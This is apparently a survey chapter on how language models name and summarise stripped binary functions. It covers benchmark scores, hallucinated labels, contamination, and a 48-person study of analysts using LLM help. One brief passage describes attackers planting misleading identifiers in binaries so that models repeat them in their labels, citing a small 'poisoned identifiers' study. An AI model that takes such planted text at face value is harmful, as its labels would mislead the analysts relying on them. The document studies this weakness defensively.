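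The high scores for 32-bit x86 in REBench are also odd. They are more than double those for x64 when the models read pseudocode, but the gap mostly disappeared when they read assembly. Phi-4, one of the better models, scored 0.17 on x86 assembly at both O0 and O3, while on x64 assembly it scored 0.13 at O0 and 0.20 at O3. The gap probably comes from the pseudocode or how it was prepared, since the processor was the same in both tests.

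Results also differ on whether assembly or pseudocode is the better input. Phi-4 did better with assembly on x64 binaries compiled at O3, but SymGen's F1 was about four times higher with pseudocode.

Training also matters a great deal. Code Llama 13B scored 0.065 on x64 in REBench, while SymGen, built on the 34B version, scored at least 0.35. Model size alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because Won and colleagues found little difference between the 7B, 13B and 34B versions. They trained each model once to cover all processors and optimisation levels and limited the input to 1,024 tokens, whereas Jiang and colleagues trained a separate model for each combination of processor and optimisation level.

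Some of REBench's low scores also come from badly formatted answers. Models left out requested names, or used up the output limit on reasoning before answering. Code Llama sometimes gave several names for one function, so it was unclear which one to score.

Both groups also tested their models on programs other than the usual open-source ones. On 812 functions from 16 Linux malware programs, SymGen scored 0.35, close to its usual results on the same type of processor. It named one function `get_random_ip`, while the original name was `getRandomPublicIP`. SymGen could have inferred "public" because the code avoids reserved address ranges, but an analyst would still understand the function's main purpose.

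SymGen also kept most of its accuracy under some simple obfuscation. Its F1 fell from 0.302 on ordinary binaries to 0.271 after control-flow flattening, which hides the order in which blocks of code run. Replacing instructions with equivalent ones made little difference. However, at least one of the test programs, bash, belongs to the collection that supplied SymGen's training data, so the model may have been trained on some of these functions in their unobfuscated form.

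Firmware was much harder. Won and colleagues tested 500 functions from the software of small ARM devices, and the best F1 was 0.05 with Ghidra's pseudocode and 0.08 with IDA Pro's. They point to names such as `HAL_delay` (HAL means "hardware abstraction layer") that did not occur in the training data. When Jiang and colleagues restored variable names and types to the pseudocode in a separate firmware test, SymGen's performance rose by 258.6%. The model had not changed, so much of the original difficulty came from the missing information.

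### Newer models on fifteen small programs

The most recent general models in any of these tests are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from late 2025. Koller and Schmidt tested them in their Reforge benchmark, along with GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 Coder and Llama 3.1 70B. None of the models had extra training for the task.

Koller and Schmidt wrote the 15 C programs themselves to control what the compiler had to handle, such as recursion or calls between files. They compiled each program for x64 at four optimisation levels and decompiled the stripped copies with Ghidra. Each model received a function's pseudocode, its calls, a summary of its control flow and details of its local variables, and had to return three names in order of preference. The seven models produced 4,837 scored predictions.

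Most of the paper concerns a problem that comes before any model sees the code. A test can only mark a name wrong if it is sure which source function the binary function came from. Koller and Schmidt first set aside functions without usable debugging information and those that the compiler or linker had added. They then applied eight checks to each remaining function:

1. The debugging information is complete and readable.
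2. The binary function matches a source function.
3. Only one source function fits.
4. The match has an overlap of at least 95%.
5. The function's addresses agree closely with those Ghidra found.
6. The function is not a helper that the compiler inserted.
7. Ghidra could resolve the jumps in the function.
8. Ghidra gave no fatal warning.

Functions that failed a check stayed in the data in separate groups, with the reason recorded. The pass rate fell from 87.2% at O0 to 74.2% at the next optimization level and 65.9% at O3. Failures at O0 usually involved functions defined in header files. The compiler copies such a function into every source file that includes the header, so several candidates fit. At higher levels, inlining and rearrangement scattered a function's code and weakened the match.

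Optimisation also removed many functions, including 55 of the original 220 at O1, which makes comparing average scores misleading. Suppose a program has ten functions at O0, of which five score 0.4 and five score 0.2, for an average of 0.30. If the compiler inlines three of the functions that scored 0.4 at O3, the average falls to 0.26, even though the remaining seven are no harder to name.

Koller and Schmidt avoided this by tracking individual functions. They matched functions by the location of their source declarations and compared scores only for those present at both O0 and O3. Each model's average change was between −0.006 and +0.033, and they found no reliable sign of a decline. The averages over all functions did fall, so the functions that disappeared were presumably easier to name than those that remained. The paper describes the remaining functions as simpler, which suggests that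 simpler code doesn't always have a name that is easier to guess.

Shang and colleagues also compared the same functions at every optimisation level, and the average F1 barely changed, from 0.207 at O0 to 0.208 at O3. Together, the two tests are good evidence that optimisation does little to reduce naming accuracy for the functions that remain in the binary. Neither test covers functions that compilers merge into others. REBench and SymGen used different functions at each level, so the small rises in their scores may reflect the choice of functions.

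### Low scores, near misses and shortlists

In Reforge, the models' mean token F1 ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The median was zero because, for more than half of the functions, the model's first choice shared no word with the original name. Depending on the model, 1.9% to 7.1% of predictions matched the original name exactly. The means were slightly higher, at 0.20 to 0.32, on functions that passed all eight checks, and these were also simpler than the functions that matched well but failed a check.

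The models' performance differed less than might be expected from their ages and sizes, and they tended to do well or badly on the same functions. Their agreement was 0.66 (1 is perfect) for functions that stayed in the same quality group at every optimisation level and 0.77 for the rest. Koller and Schmidt conclude that a function's difficulty depends more on what its pseudocode contains than on the model. However, they tested only a few small programs and decline to rank the models on them.

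Some zero-scoring names were good, such as "matrix multiplication" for `mat_multiply`. To see how common this was, the researchers rescored every prediction with embeddings. They first tried CodeBERT, a model made for code, but it was poor at telling true pairs of names from random ones. They then chose a general sentence model, which gave a true pair a higher similarity than a random pair about 78% of the time.

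They then set a threshold that only 5% of random pairs exceeded. Among the predictions with a token F1 of zero, 19.3% exceeded it. Subtracting the 5% expected by chance leaves about one in seven of these names as apt. That is roughly 8% of all predictions, so near synonyms explain only a small part of the low scores.

As a group, the other zero-scoring names were about as similar to the originals as random names were, and Koller and Schmidt call them genuinely unrelated. This may be too strong, because the embedding model compared only the two short names, not the code. If a programmer chose an obscure name, a language model's plain, correct description of the function could look unrelated to it.

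Using the best of a model's three names instead of its first improved the score for 13.6% to 26.7% of functions, with a mean gain of about 0.06 to 0.12. The researchers tested two ways of choosing a name without knowing the answer, to see how much of this maximum gain was achievable.

The first was to take the name the model reported the most confidence in. This picked the model's first choice in all 4,837 cases, because no model gave a lower-ranked name more confidence than a higher-ranked one. For an analyst choosing among the three names, the confidence figures therefore add no information beyond the order. They could still help compare different functions, for example if low confidence marked the labels most in need of checking, but this experiment doesn't test that.

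The second method chose the name with the most characters in common with identifiers in the pseudocode. It improved 3.3% of predictions and worsened 4.9%. A typical stripped function had only two meaningful words left in its body, so in 69% of cases the method couldn't separate the candidates. Choosing at random did even worse, lowering the mean F1 by 0.073, so the models' own ranking is better than chance. Koller and Schmidt think that better choices will need evidence from outside the function, such as its callers. An analyst who has already read those callers may be able to choose better, but the study didn't test this.

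### What a naming score measures

Even people would have trouble matching the name a programmer chose for a function. Won and colleagues cite an experiment in which two developers had only a 6.9% chance of independently choosing the same name for the same function. Reforge's exact-match rate of 1.9% to 7.1% seems less poor by comparison, although the comparison is rough because the two studies used different functions.

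SymGen's errors show what the score penalises. For `dico_handle_command`, it proposed `do_command`, which loses marks for omitting the project's name. For `set_uint32`, it proposed `assign`. That function copies a 32-bit number to an address, but the pseudocode had lost the type name that explains "uint32". `assign` describes the remaining code accurately but vaguely, and Jiang and colleagues' scoring treats it as an error. When they restored the type, SymGen proposed `writ_uint32_t`.

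A low F1 therefore shows that a model failed to recover the author's words, but the model may still have understood the function. Differences in wording do not explain all the low scores, however. The experts who graded names for BinJudgeBench allowed for different wording and still gave low grades on average. Some names, such as `GetUnusedDriveLetter`, also describe the wrong behaviour.

None of these tests includes a model released in 2026. Newer models may well score higher, since models from 2024 and 2025 clearly beat those from 2023 in REBench. On x64 at O3, for example, Phi-4 scored 0.162 and Llama 2 scored 0.035. But however well a model reads code, it can't find the word "dico" in a function that no longer contains it. Unless a model gets such words from elsewhere in the binary or memorized the program in training, its token F1 will stay well below 1, even if it correctly identifies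 what every function does.

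## How labels mislead: invented details, false cues and recognised programs

A low naming score can reflect very different mistakes, from a vague name such as `assign` to a misleading one such as `GetUnusedDriveLetter`. Hu and colleagues list hallucination, meaning content that the code doesn't support, among the regular problems of language models in reverse engineering. Other labels mislead because the model repeats a real but misleading clue or draws on its memory of a public program.

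### Kinds of error

A model can misread what a function does. In an example from *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement*, the original function fills an array with numbers that start at the input value and rise by two. The model's C version was readable and compiled, but its formula, `(i + 1) * 2 + size`, gave the wrong numbers. The model corrected the formula after a test of the code exposed the error, but a label can't be tested this way because it can't be executed.

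A model can also identify an operation correctly but invent its purpose. For example, the label "Counts the commas in a CSV row" for `count_commas` invents the CSV row if the model based the label only on the function itself. Codex did something similar when it described a program that deletes files on request as a backdoor.

Some labels are accurate but too general to distinguish one function from another. A model named a function that reads a temperature `sensor_data_processing`, which could fit a dozen functions in a weather station's firmware. The BinJudgeBench experts penalised such names, but they graded labels one at a time, so their grades don't show whether several functions in one program would get the same description.

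A correct label is not always good evidence that the label is based on the code itself. A model that recognises a function from OpenSSL may repeat OpenSSL's documentation from its training data. The analyst cannot tell this from the label, and the same model could do much worse on an unpublished function.

### What recovered source code reveals

The best measurements of misread operations come from source code recovery, a related task in which a model rewrites a compiled function as readable C that can be recompiled. Researchers can run the result and compare its behaviour with the original's.

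Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods in *SoK: Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?* ("SoK" stands for systematisation of knowledge, a paper that organises and assesses a field). They took 500 functions from ExeBench, a public collection of C functions with tests, and compiled each one for nine processor architectures at five optimisation levels, with and without symbols, which gave 45,000 samples. The study didn't test function names or summaries as labels.

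Recovered code could fail to compile, compile with the wrong signature so that the test program couldn't call it, or run but give a different result from the original. The table covers the five methods that start from pseudocode. The last column uses a published index to compare the readability of the recovered code with that of the pseudocode. A positive number means the recovered code is more readable.

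| Method | Compiles and can be called | Also passes the tests | Change in readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 64% | 58% | +0.05 |
| SK2Decompile | 53% | 33% | +0.33 |
| FidelityGPT | 47% | 35% | +0.42 |
| LLM4Decompile | 42% | 26% | +0.10 |
| DeGPT | 30% | 25% | +0.31 |

FidelityGPT produced the most readable code, but about a quarter of its functions that the test program could call failed the tests. Agent4Decompile, which returns compiler errors and test results to the model, produced code that was barely easier to read than the pseudocode, yet only about one in ten of its callable functions failed. For SK2Decompile, nearly four in ten failed. Readability was a poor guide to correctness here, and there is little reason to think that fluent labels are more reliable.

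The types of failure apply to labels better than the percentages do. A wrong signature corresponds to a label that misstates what a function takes or returns, and code that produces a different result corresponds to a label that misdescribes the operation. Labels can't be compiled, so they lack the easiest check available for recovered code. But a label contains far less detail than code, so a model can make a serious coding error and still produce a correct label.

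*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) gives an example, the function `decode6`, which converts an index into x and y coordinates on a grid divided into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end. SK2Decompile's version used a single variable for both the fixed width of six and the width of the last band. It passed all ten tests supplied with the function because none of them reached the last band. For an index of 100 on a grid 16 wide and 8 high, the original returns (12, 6) and SK2Decompile's version returns (8, −2). The label "converts an index to coordinates in six-column bands" would fit both versions.

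Tests of behaviour can't detect an invented purpose. If a model renamed `sub_401C40` as `count_csv_fields` and left its code unchanged, the function would still pass every test. The effect of stripping is consistent with this. Agent4Decompile's pass rate was 59% with symbols and 58% without them, but in Jin and colleagues' test, removing the names cut the similarity score for summaries by more than half.

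Liu and colleagues also developed a stricter test, which generates inputs that exercise as much of the original function as possible, runs the recovered version on the same inputs and compares the results. Of 12,133 recovered functions that had passed all their supplied tests, 4.9% behaved differently on the new inputs. Of those, 77% gave a wrong output without crashing. Kohli and colleagues relied on ExeBench's own test generator, so some of the functions they counted as correct may have had similar faults.

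Many of the changes involved details the model had added. A decompiler leaves unknown parts visibly unknown, for example by printing `*(_DWORD *)(a1+40)` for the four bytes at offset 40 from the first argument. To turn this into ordinary C, a model has to supply a field name or type that the binary doesn't contain. Among compiled functions from GitHub libraries, 53% of those with an introduced field, type or called function behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without one. Difficult functions might lead to both additions and errors, so the comparison doesn't prove that the additions cause the errors.

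For security work, the most worrying additions and changes are those that hide a flaw. Liu and colleagues tested 287 functions with known vulnerabilities and found that LLM4Decompile's versions of 25 no longer crashed on input that crashed the originals. A label could do similar harm by mentioning a length check that the function doesn't perform.

The stricter test addresses misread operations, but setting up the comparison requires the original source code, which an analyst of an unknown binary doesn't have. The test also covers only the inputs it generates, which reached an average of 82% of the branches (alternative paths through the code) in the GitHub functions.

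### The same program in three forms

*Can LLMs Consistently Describe Programs Across Source Code, Assembly, and Binary Representations?* (Bērziņš, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, tested model-written descriptions of 5,000 programs, half of them labelled as malware. Qwen3.5-2B, a small model with two billion parameters, received each program as source code, assembly and raw bytes in hexadecimal, in separate prompts. It wrote a one-sentence description five times for each form, for a total of 75,000 descriptions.

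Bērziņš used embeddings to measure how similar descriptions of the same program were. The average similarity was 0.56 between assembly and source descriptions, 0.48 between assembly and raw-byte descriptions, and 0.37 between source and raw-byte descriptions. An LLM judge ranked the pairs in the same order, but its average scores ranged only from 2.75 to 2.88 out of 5. Without a score for descriptions of unrelated programs, it is hard to tell how much agreement 0.56 represents, so the order is more informative than the numbers.

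For one program, the model's description lost detail when it worked from assembly or raw bytes instead of source code. From the source code, it wrote that the function checks for a data source, tries to call a handler and then examines mailboxes, or returns an error code. From the assembly, it described file operations, "library invocations" and a final clean-up, but no mailboxes. From the raw bytes, it described Windows calls "likely involving process creation, service registration, or network communication", none of which matches the mailbox check.

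The prompt included an instruction not to invent behaviour that the input didn't support. The last description is vague and partly invented. A malware analyst could easily mistake it for a finding, because malware often registers services and contacts servers.

Bērziņš suggests that analysts treat disagreement between forms as a reason to inspect a program more closely. Agreement is weaker evidence, because without source code an analyst can compare only forms that all lack the original names, and the same model may make the same guess from each. The study used one small model and no pseudocode, so a larger model working from a decompiler's output might well be more consistent.

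### Why names and strings pull a label

Programmers usually choose names that fit their code, so a model can learn to predict what a function does from its name alone, and this works well on ordinary source code. In a stripped function, an error message or the name of a library function may be the only readable text left, and a model that relies on words will give that text a lot of weight.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, measured this effect in source code. They replaced the names in one function with names from an unrelated function and left the operations unchanged. A model then had to choose between the correct description and the description of the unrelated function.

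GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 98.98% of the time with the original names and did equally well with placeholders such as `var0`. With the misleading names, its accuracy fell to 76.11%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 92.84% to 52.39%, close to chance. When the models wrote one-sentence summaries instead, the wording shifted towards the unrelated function but generally stayed closer to the correct one.

A wrong name was therefore worse than no name, but Shen and colleagues found a limit to this effect. When the surrounding code already determined a variable's type, a misleading name changed models' accuracy in identifying that type by at most about three percentage points, and sometimes improved it. Names may well have the most influence on questions the code leaves open, such as what a function is for.

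Small reasoning models show a similar weakness. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested how well models predict a function's output. A model with seven billion parameters got 63.8% right with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless names and 51.8% with misleading ones. In an earlier experiment with people, the most experienced participants did better with misleading names than with the originals, but there were only 50 participants, all undergraduates, so the result may be partly chance.

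A model can also keep a wrong name left in the code even when it describes the operation correctly. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), a small case study of JavaScript, reports this for Claude Opus 4.6, whose own comments contained the correct descriptions. Attackers can exploit this kind of reliance on leftover names by planting misleading text in a binary.

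Even a genuine cue can mislead a model. *ICALL-BENCH* (2026) describes a call in the XML library libxml2 that takes its target from a slot in memory. The binary initially links this slot to `malloc`, the standard memory allocation function, but the program later overwrites it with the address of its own allocation function. Some models still named `malloc` as the target, and one found no target inside the binary.

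In this case "allocates memory" would still be a reasonable label, because the program's own function also calls `malloc`. But an analyst who accepted the models' answer wouldn't look at that function or notice anything else it does. The later instruction that overwrites the slot reveals the error, but a prompt limited to the calling function could leave that instruction out.

Shen and colleagues' renaming test helps show how much a model depends on names. The researchers also tried prompt changes and fine-tuning, but misleading names still lowered performance. Their main test left text strings unchanged, so it doesn't measure how strongly a misleading error message affects a label. The models were fairly old, and newer ones may be less affected.

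### When the model already knows the program

Most tests of labelling use open-source programs, whose source code is often in the models' training data. This contamination can make test scores a poor guide to how well a model labels programs it has not seen.

If a test includes a stripped function from OpenSSL, a distinctive constant or error message may be enough for a model to recognise the function and produce its original name, including words that nothing in the code supports. This raises the model's score as much as working out the name from the code would. Recognition helps much less when an analyst is examining new malware or a company's private firmware.

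Recognising a program is often useful because commercial firmware contains a lot of open-source code. But the manufacturer may have used an old version or changed the function. A label the model writes from memory might then mention a security check that this version lacks, which would mislead the analyst about the function's security.

Remembered labels are hard to identify because they look like any other correct label. *Reveree* (2026) tests for memory in a related task, capture-the-flag challenges, in which a solver must find hidden text called a flag. Each model received only the description of a challenge, not the program. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 7.4% of the challenges from picoCTF, a public competition, and at least four consecutive characters of the flag for 25.9%. The set was probably small, since two out of 27 challenges would give 7.4%.

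On a second set, NYU-CTF, no model gave an exact flag and partial matches reached at most 3.3%, so contamination can vary widely between public tests. This check finds answers that a model can recall from a description alone, but not those it would recall only after seeing the code, which are probably more important for labelling.

Researchers can also keep the test material private. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) introduces SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering benchmark with unreleased programs and tasks. Secrecy keeps the test out of future training data, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting the programs or checking the reference answers. Models may still recognise any public library code that the private programs contain.

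Testing models on newly written programs has a similar limit. Koller and Schmidt wrote their own test programs, so models are unlikely to have memorised them whole. But a function such as `mat_multiply` carries out a standard operation that appears many times in their training data, and the unfamiliar parts of a real program may be harder to name.

Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that ExeBench is older than the training cut-offs of all the models they used and may be in the models' training data. They argue that their focus is on comparing methods, and Bērziņš makes a similar argument about comparing forms of the same program. This is reasonable as long as contamination helps each method or form about equally, but it might not, since a model may recognise a program more easily from readable source code than from raw bytes.

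### How one wrong label can spread

Once somebody saves a label, it affects more than the function it describes. The system in *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (2026) labels functions from the bottom up, starting with those that call no others and then moving to their callers. For each caller, the prompt includes the new names and summaries of the functions it calls directly. The system later uses the renamed code and its summary to look for known attack techniques.

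Labelling functions before their callers makes the callers easier to label, but it also lets an early mistake spread through the program. There seem to be no published measurements of how far such mistakes spread, so the size of the problem has to be inferred.

Suppose `sub_401C40` counts commas in a list of program options, but the model names it `count_csv_fields`. Its caller now appears to handle CSV data, so the model names the caller `parse_csv_row` and the next function up `import_spreadsheet`. Each name is sensible given the one before, so the three labels seem to support each other, even though they all depend on the same guess.

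The risk grows with the number of calls. If one label in ten were wrong and errors were independent, a function that calls five others would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of receiving at least one wrong label in its prompt. Errors are unlikely to be independent, and many would do no harm because the caller's own code would outweigh them. Still, Shen and colleagues' results suggest that models often fail to overrule a wrong name. Su and colleagues also found that adding poorly matched generated comments to a prompt made GPT-3.5's summaries worse, which is probably the closest existing measurement of this effect.

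Some systems revisit or filter labels. The malware system gives temporary summaries to functions that call each other in a loop, then revisits them once it has more context. This fills in missing information in the loop, but the basic procedure doesn't recheck a finished label lower in the call chain when it conflicts with a caller. Kohli and colleagues describe a system by Gagnon and colleagues that searches public source code for matching functions and passes only confident matches along the call chain. That should stop many weak guesses from spreading, but a confident wrong match would still get through, and a function with no public source would have no correct match.

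## What labels do for human analysts

A good score shows that a label resembles a reference or satisfies a judge, not that it helps anybody understand a program. Even the 12 people who rated summaries for Su and colleagues had the source code and no program to analyse. Basque and colleagues tested the effect on analysts directly by having 48 people reverse engineer two stripped programs, one with a language model's help and one without.

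### From a survey to an experiment

The study began with a survey of 153 practitioners. Apart from summarising and renaming functions, respondents used models to identify well-known functions (28.8%), rename variables (28.1%) and look for vulnerabilities (17.1%). About two-thirds found the models occasionally helpful, a quarter very helpful and 7% unhelpful. Respondents liked the models' explanations of decompiled code and known algorithms. They complained that wrong answers wasted their time and that models did worse on large, obfuscated or heavily mathematical functions.

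Basque and colleagues built these uses into a plugin for IDA Pro. Participants could right-click a function and ask for a summary, a name, new variable names, the name of a known algorithm, possible vulnerabilities or documentation for a library call. The plugin sent the function's pseudocode to the model, so most answers were based on one function without its callers. Participants could add context through a chat box. They chose from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro, with GPT-4o as the default.

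With the help of 13 experts, the researchers wrote two programs of 26 functions each, about 900 lines of C in total. RPC is a server that receives encoded, compressed and encrypted commands. Secrets stores encrypted files for several users. Each program hides a flag, and participants had to explain in writing how to obtain it. They could read the code in IDA Pro but couldn't run it or use a debugger.

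The 48 participants were 24 self-described experts, with an average of six years' experience, and 24 self-described novices, with an average of two. Each participant analysed both programs, and the researchers chose at random which one had the plugin's LLM features. The participants worked for 109 hours in total, or about 69 minutes per person on each program, and sent the models 1,517 queries.

### How the researchers scored understanding

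Two researchers graded each of the 96 written solutions against seven checkpoints, and a fully correct solution earned an eighth point. They agreed on 98% of the individual points. The checkpoints were:

| RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|
| The operation that reads the flag | The program manages files |
| The administrator's name and password | The files can be encrypted |
| Random numbers that depend on the clock | A stored hash derived from each password |
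| Data that is encrypted or hashed | A weak method of deriving keys |
| Base64, a way to write data as text | Path traversal, a flaw that exposes files in other folders |
| Run-length encoding, a simple form of compression | AES, a cipher |
| TEA, a small cipher | DJB2, a hash function |

For the main comparison, Basque and colleagues divided each score by the time taken:

understanding rate = score ÷ minutes spent on the program

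This measure depends on speed as well as understanding. Someone who gives up after 20 minutes with two points has a rate of 0.10 points per minute, while someone who earns all eight points in 100 minutes has a rate of 0.08. A higher rate with an LLM therefore doesn't necessarily mean people understood more of the program by the end.

Three of the eight points for RPC and two of the eight for Secrets require only the name of a standard algorithm, so a participant could earn them by copying a correct label into the written solution. This may favour the LLM condition, since language models are good at recognising standard algorithms.

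### Novices sped up and experts did not

Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without an LLM and 0.07 with one, a reported increase of 98.55% before rounding. With an LLM, their rate was not significantly different from the experts', but a study with 24 people in each group could easily miss a moderate difference. Another passage in the paper gives the novices' rate without an LLM as 0.06, which would make the increase far smaller, so its size is less certain than the figure of 98.55% suggests.

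In a talk about the study, Basque and colleagues said that the improvement often came from function summaries. Their example is `sub_2609`, a stripped function full of shifts and other bitwise operations. It contains 1640531527, the same constant that identifies the XTEA cipher in Chen and colleagues' example. The model labelled it "This function decrypts one 64-bit block using TEA (Tiny Encryption Algorithm)." A novice who had never seen the constant might have spent a long time on that function. One novice was amazed that the model recognised TEA and Base64 almost instantly, leaving more time for the rest of the program.

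Summaries made up 625 of the 1,517 queries. In 154 cases, participants followed a summary by renaming the function themselves, and those who did this tended to have higher understanding rates. But no group had only summaries, so the study can't separate the effect of summaries from that of the other features.

Experts' average rate rose slightly with an LLM, but the change was not statistically significant. They used the models nearly as much as novices did, making 728 queries to the novices' 789. They also had room to improve, since they averaged only 4.79 out of 8 without an LLM.

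The overall average doesn't show how using an LLM changed where experts spent their time. On four functions that implement standard algorithms, including TEA and Base64 decoding, experts with an LLM were faster, by up to 2.4 times according to the abstract and at least 248% according to the results section. On two functions specific to the test programs, they took at least 314% longer on average. They also returned to one of these, a request handler, up to 14 more times.

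Experts recognized standard algorithms faster, but they weren't measurably faster at understanding the whole program. Basque and colleagues think the experts used the time they saved to study the custom code. That is plausible, but poor answers about the custom functions could also have slowed them down.

### More names did not mean more understanding

Participants recovered more names, comments and types when they had an LLM. The experts' average rose from 54 to 84 per program, and the novices' from 41 to 67. The paper reports an increase of at least 66%, but these averages give 56% for experts and 63% for novices.

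Understanding scores correlated significantly with the additions that participants made themselves, but not with those that models made directly. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name helps a person understand a function because it requires a definite idea of what the function does. The correlation could also arise because people who understand a program find it easier to name its parts. Names that participants wrote after reading a model's summary counted as their own, so the analysis doesn't show that the summaries were useless.

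Some of the names the models gave were wrong. The researchers compared names by meaning, so `handle_connection` counted as correct for `handle_request`. For 13 functions that implement known algorithms, the models were right 85% of the time and people 66%. The researchers call this difference significant but give a p-value of 0.4, which may be a misprint for 0.04. For the other 37 functions, the models were right 57% of the time and people 65%, but this difference was not significant.

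These accuracy figures fit the changes in experts' reading times. The models were most reliable on code found in many public programs and much less reliable on code specific to each test program.

Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, also found that more names didn't necessarily help. They gave 40 students and professionals four decompiled functions, with two questions about each. For each function, they randomly assigned each participant to see either plain pseudocode or a version with variable names and types from DIRTY, a machine-learning tool. The names and types made no significant difference to accuracy or speed, although participants preferred the names.

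One function in the study visited every item in a tree and called another function on each. DIRTY had swapped the labels of two of the function's arguments, so the argument labelled as a comparison function was extra data. Nearly everyone who saw plain pseudocode matched the arguments to their purposes correctly, but almost half of those who saw DIRTY's labels got them wrong. The participants who answered correctly had checked how the code used each argument. Across the study, participants who gave wrong answers rated DIRTY's types as more helpful than those who answered correctly did.

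Yang and colleagues found no consistent link between how closely DIRTY's names matched the originals and how well people performed. On some measures, people answered more slowly and less accurately when the names were closer to the originals. The study used only four functions, so this may reflect which functions were hard to understand. Still, it is a reason not to treat a higher naming score as proof that a tool is more useful.

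Comments written in advance have also had unclear effects. In *REx86* (2025), students had three hours to work out the intent of a small, specially written malware program. About 33% succeeded without model-written comments, 31% with comments from a general code model, and 53% with comments from REx86, a version of that model further trained on assembly. The two groups with comments could also chat with their model. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the analysis covered only 43 students, nine of them in the group without comments.

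### The cost of invented vulnerabilities

Basque and colleagues found at least one misunderstanding of the program in 20 of the 96 written solutions. Ten came from people with an LLM and ten from people without one, so LLM access didn't make misunderstandings more common overall.

In their solutions for RPC, three participants reported a buffer overflow (a flaw in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory) that did not exist. Each had asked a model to find vulnerabilities, and it had hallucinated one. The answers concerned different functions, and each participant spent at least 231% more time than average on the function concerned. According to the researchers' talk, all three ended early with an incorrect solution.

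The talk describes this as three detected hallucinations in 1,517 responses, or less than 1%. That figure understates how often the models were wrong, because it counts only inventions that reached a participant's written solution. The models were 57% accurate at naming ordinary functions, so they must have given many more wrong answers. Most presumably did little harm because participants ignored or corrected them. Participants used the vulnerability command only 34 times, so if all three inventions came from it, they occurred in about one in eleven of those queries.

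EURECOM, a French research centre that took part in the study, gives a much higher figure online, saying that LLM suggestions led participants to pursue false ideas in about 20% of sessions. This appears to be the share of solutions that contained any misunderstanding, and half of those solutions came from participants who had no LLM.

People who used the vulnerability command more often had lower understanding scores. Some may have turned to it because they were already stuck, so the correlation doesn't prove the command caused the low scores. But the three invented flaws show how it could. An analyst can correct a wrong function name by reading the function, but may have to examine much more code to rule out a reported flaw.

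### When a query helped

The researchers also compared the ten participants who had the highest understanding rates when using an LLM with the ten who had the lowest. The top ten were five novices and five experts, while the bottom ten included only one expert. The groups made similar numbers of queries, 29 and 37 on average, and neither favoured a particular feature.

The best ten analysts made 1.71 queries per function, against 3.43 for the worst ten, and queried functions longer than the median of 31 lines about half as often. Nine of the best ten usually made all their queries about a function the first time they opened it. Basque and colleagues conclude that models are most useful for a quick first look and that repeated questions bring less benefit.

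The advice is sensible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. People return to a function and ask again when they don't understand it, so difficulty may cause the repeated queries. To test the advice, researchers would have to tell some participants to ask early and others to ask late.

Some participants began with the innermost functions and worked outwards, as some automatic systems do. They averaged 26 seconds per function, compared with 47 for those who worked through the program in order. The researchers rate this effect as small. One expert said that naming the inner functions first led to better answers about their callers.

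### Why a correct label may save an expert little time

An analyst who plans to rely on a label has to check it, which can take as long as reading the function. To confirm a label for `count_commas`, for example, an expert would have to read nearly all of its code, and by then could have written the label unaided.

Suppose a function takes *r* minutes to read without a label. Reading and checking the label takes *c* minutes, the label is wrong with probability *q*, and a wrong label costs an extra *w* minutes. On average, the label saves time only if

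*c* + *q* × *w* < *r*

Suppose an analyst needs five minutes to understand a function without a label, a label has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and each wrong label adds ten minutes. If the function is a standard cipher, an expert might check the label in one minute by looking for a familiar constant, for an expected total of two minutes. If the code is custom, checking might take four and a half minutes, for an expected total of five and a half, which is longer than working without the label.

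Novices take longer than experts to read the same function, so a label can save them more time. They may also check labels less, which raises their understanding rate as long as the labels are right. One expert in the study worried that novices would get through many programs without understanding them.

According to EURECOM, the work of checking and correcting answers often cancels out experts' gains. It compares the result with a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. The reverse-engineering study didn't measure how long participants spent checking answers, so this explanation for the experts' result is unconfirmed.

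Participants had a more favourable impression of the LLM. Of the 48, 44 agreed that it helped them understand functions faster, and 34 felt more confident in their solutions. The experts may have been thinking of the standard algorithms, on which they did save time.

A label can also save time by letting an analyst skip a function. Skipping a function requires less certainty than relying on its label in a final report, but the analyst must still judge whether the function matters. In Secrets, novices kept returning to a function that lists files, though nobody needed it to solve the task. The label "Lists the files in a folder" would have been correct, but participants would still have had to decide whether listing files was relevant.

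### Small programs and older models

Each program had only 26 functions, so participants could look at all of them and had little to gain from skipping any. Labels may well be more useful in firmware with thousands of functions, where even an expert must leave most of the code unread. Wrong labels could also do more harm there, because an analyst would be less likely to open a mislabelled function and notice the error.

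The programs were also simpler than much real software in that they contained no obfuscation and no advanced mathematics beyond hashing and encryption. According to the paper's text, 81% of participants considered them representative of real software, but its table of responses gives 31 out of 48, or 65%. Analysts also normally have a debugger, which could quickly expose some wrong labels. If a function is labelled as decrypting data, for instance, an analyst can run it and look at the result.

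The study's models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers wrote most of the prompts. A newer model might give experts more accurate labels for custom code, where those in the study saved no time. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the same two programs to newer models working as agents, and the best matched the strongest human participants. The agents worked alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much the newer models would help an expert.

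## Agents that analyse whole programs

An agent reverse engineers a program by calling tools over many steps. These typically include a decompiler and commands that search for text strings or find a function's callers. The model writes a command, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the output to the model's context, the text the model can use at the next step. This continues until the model gives an answer.

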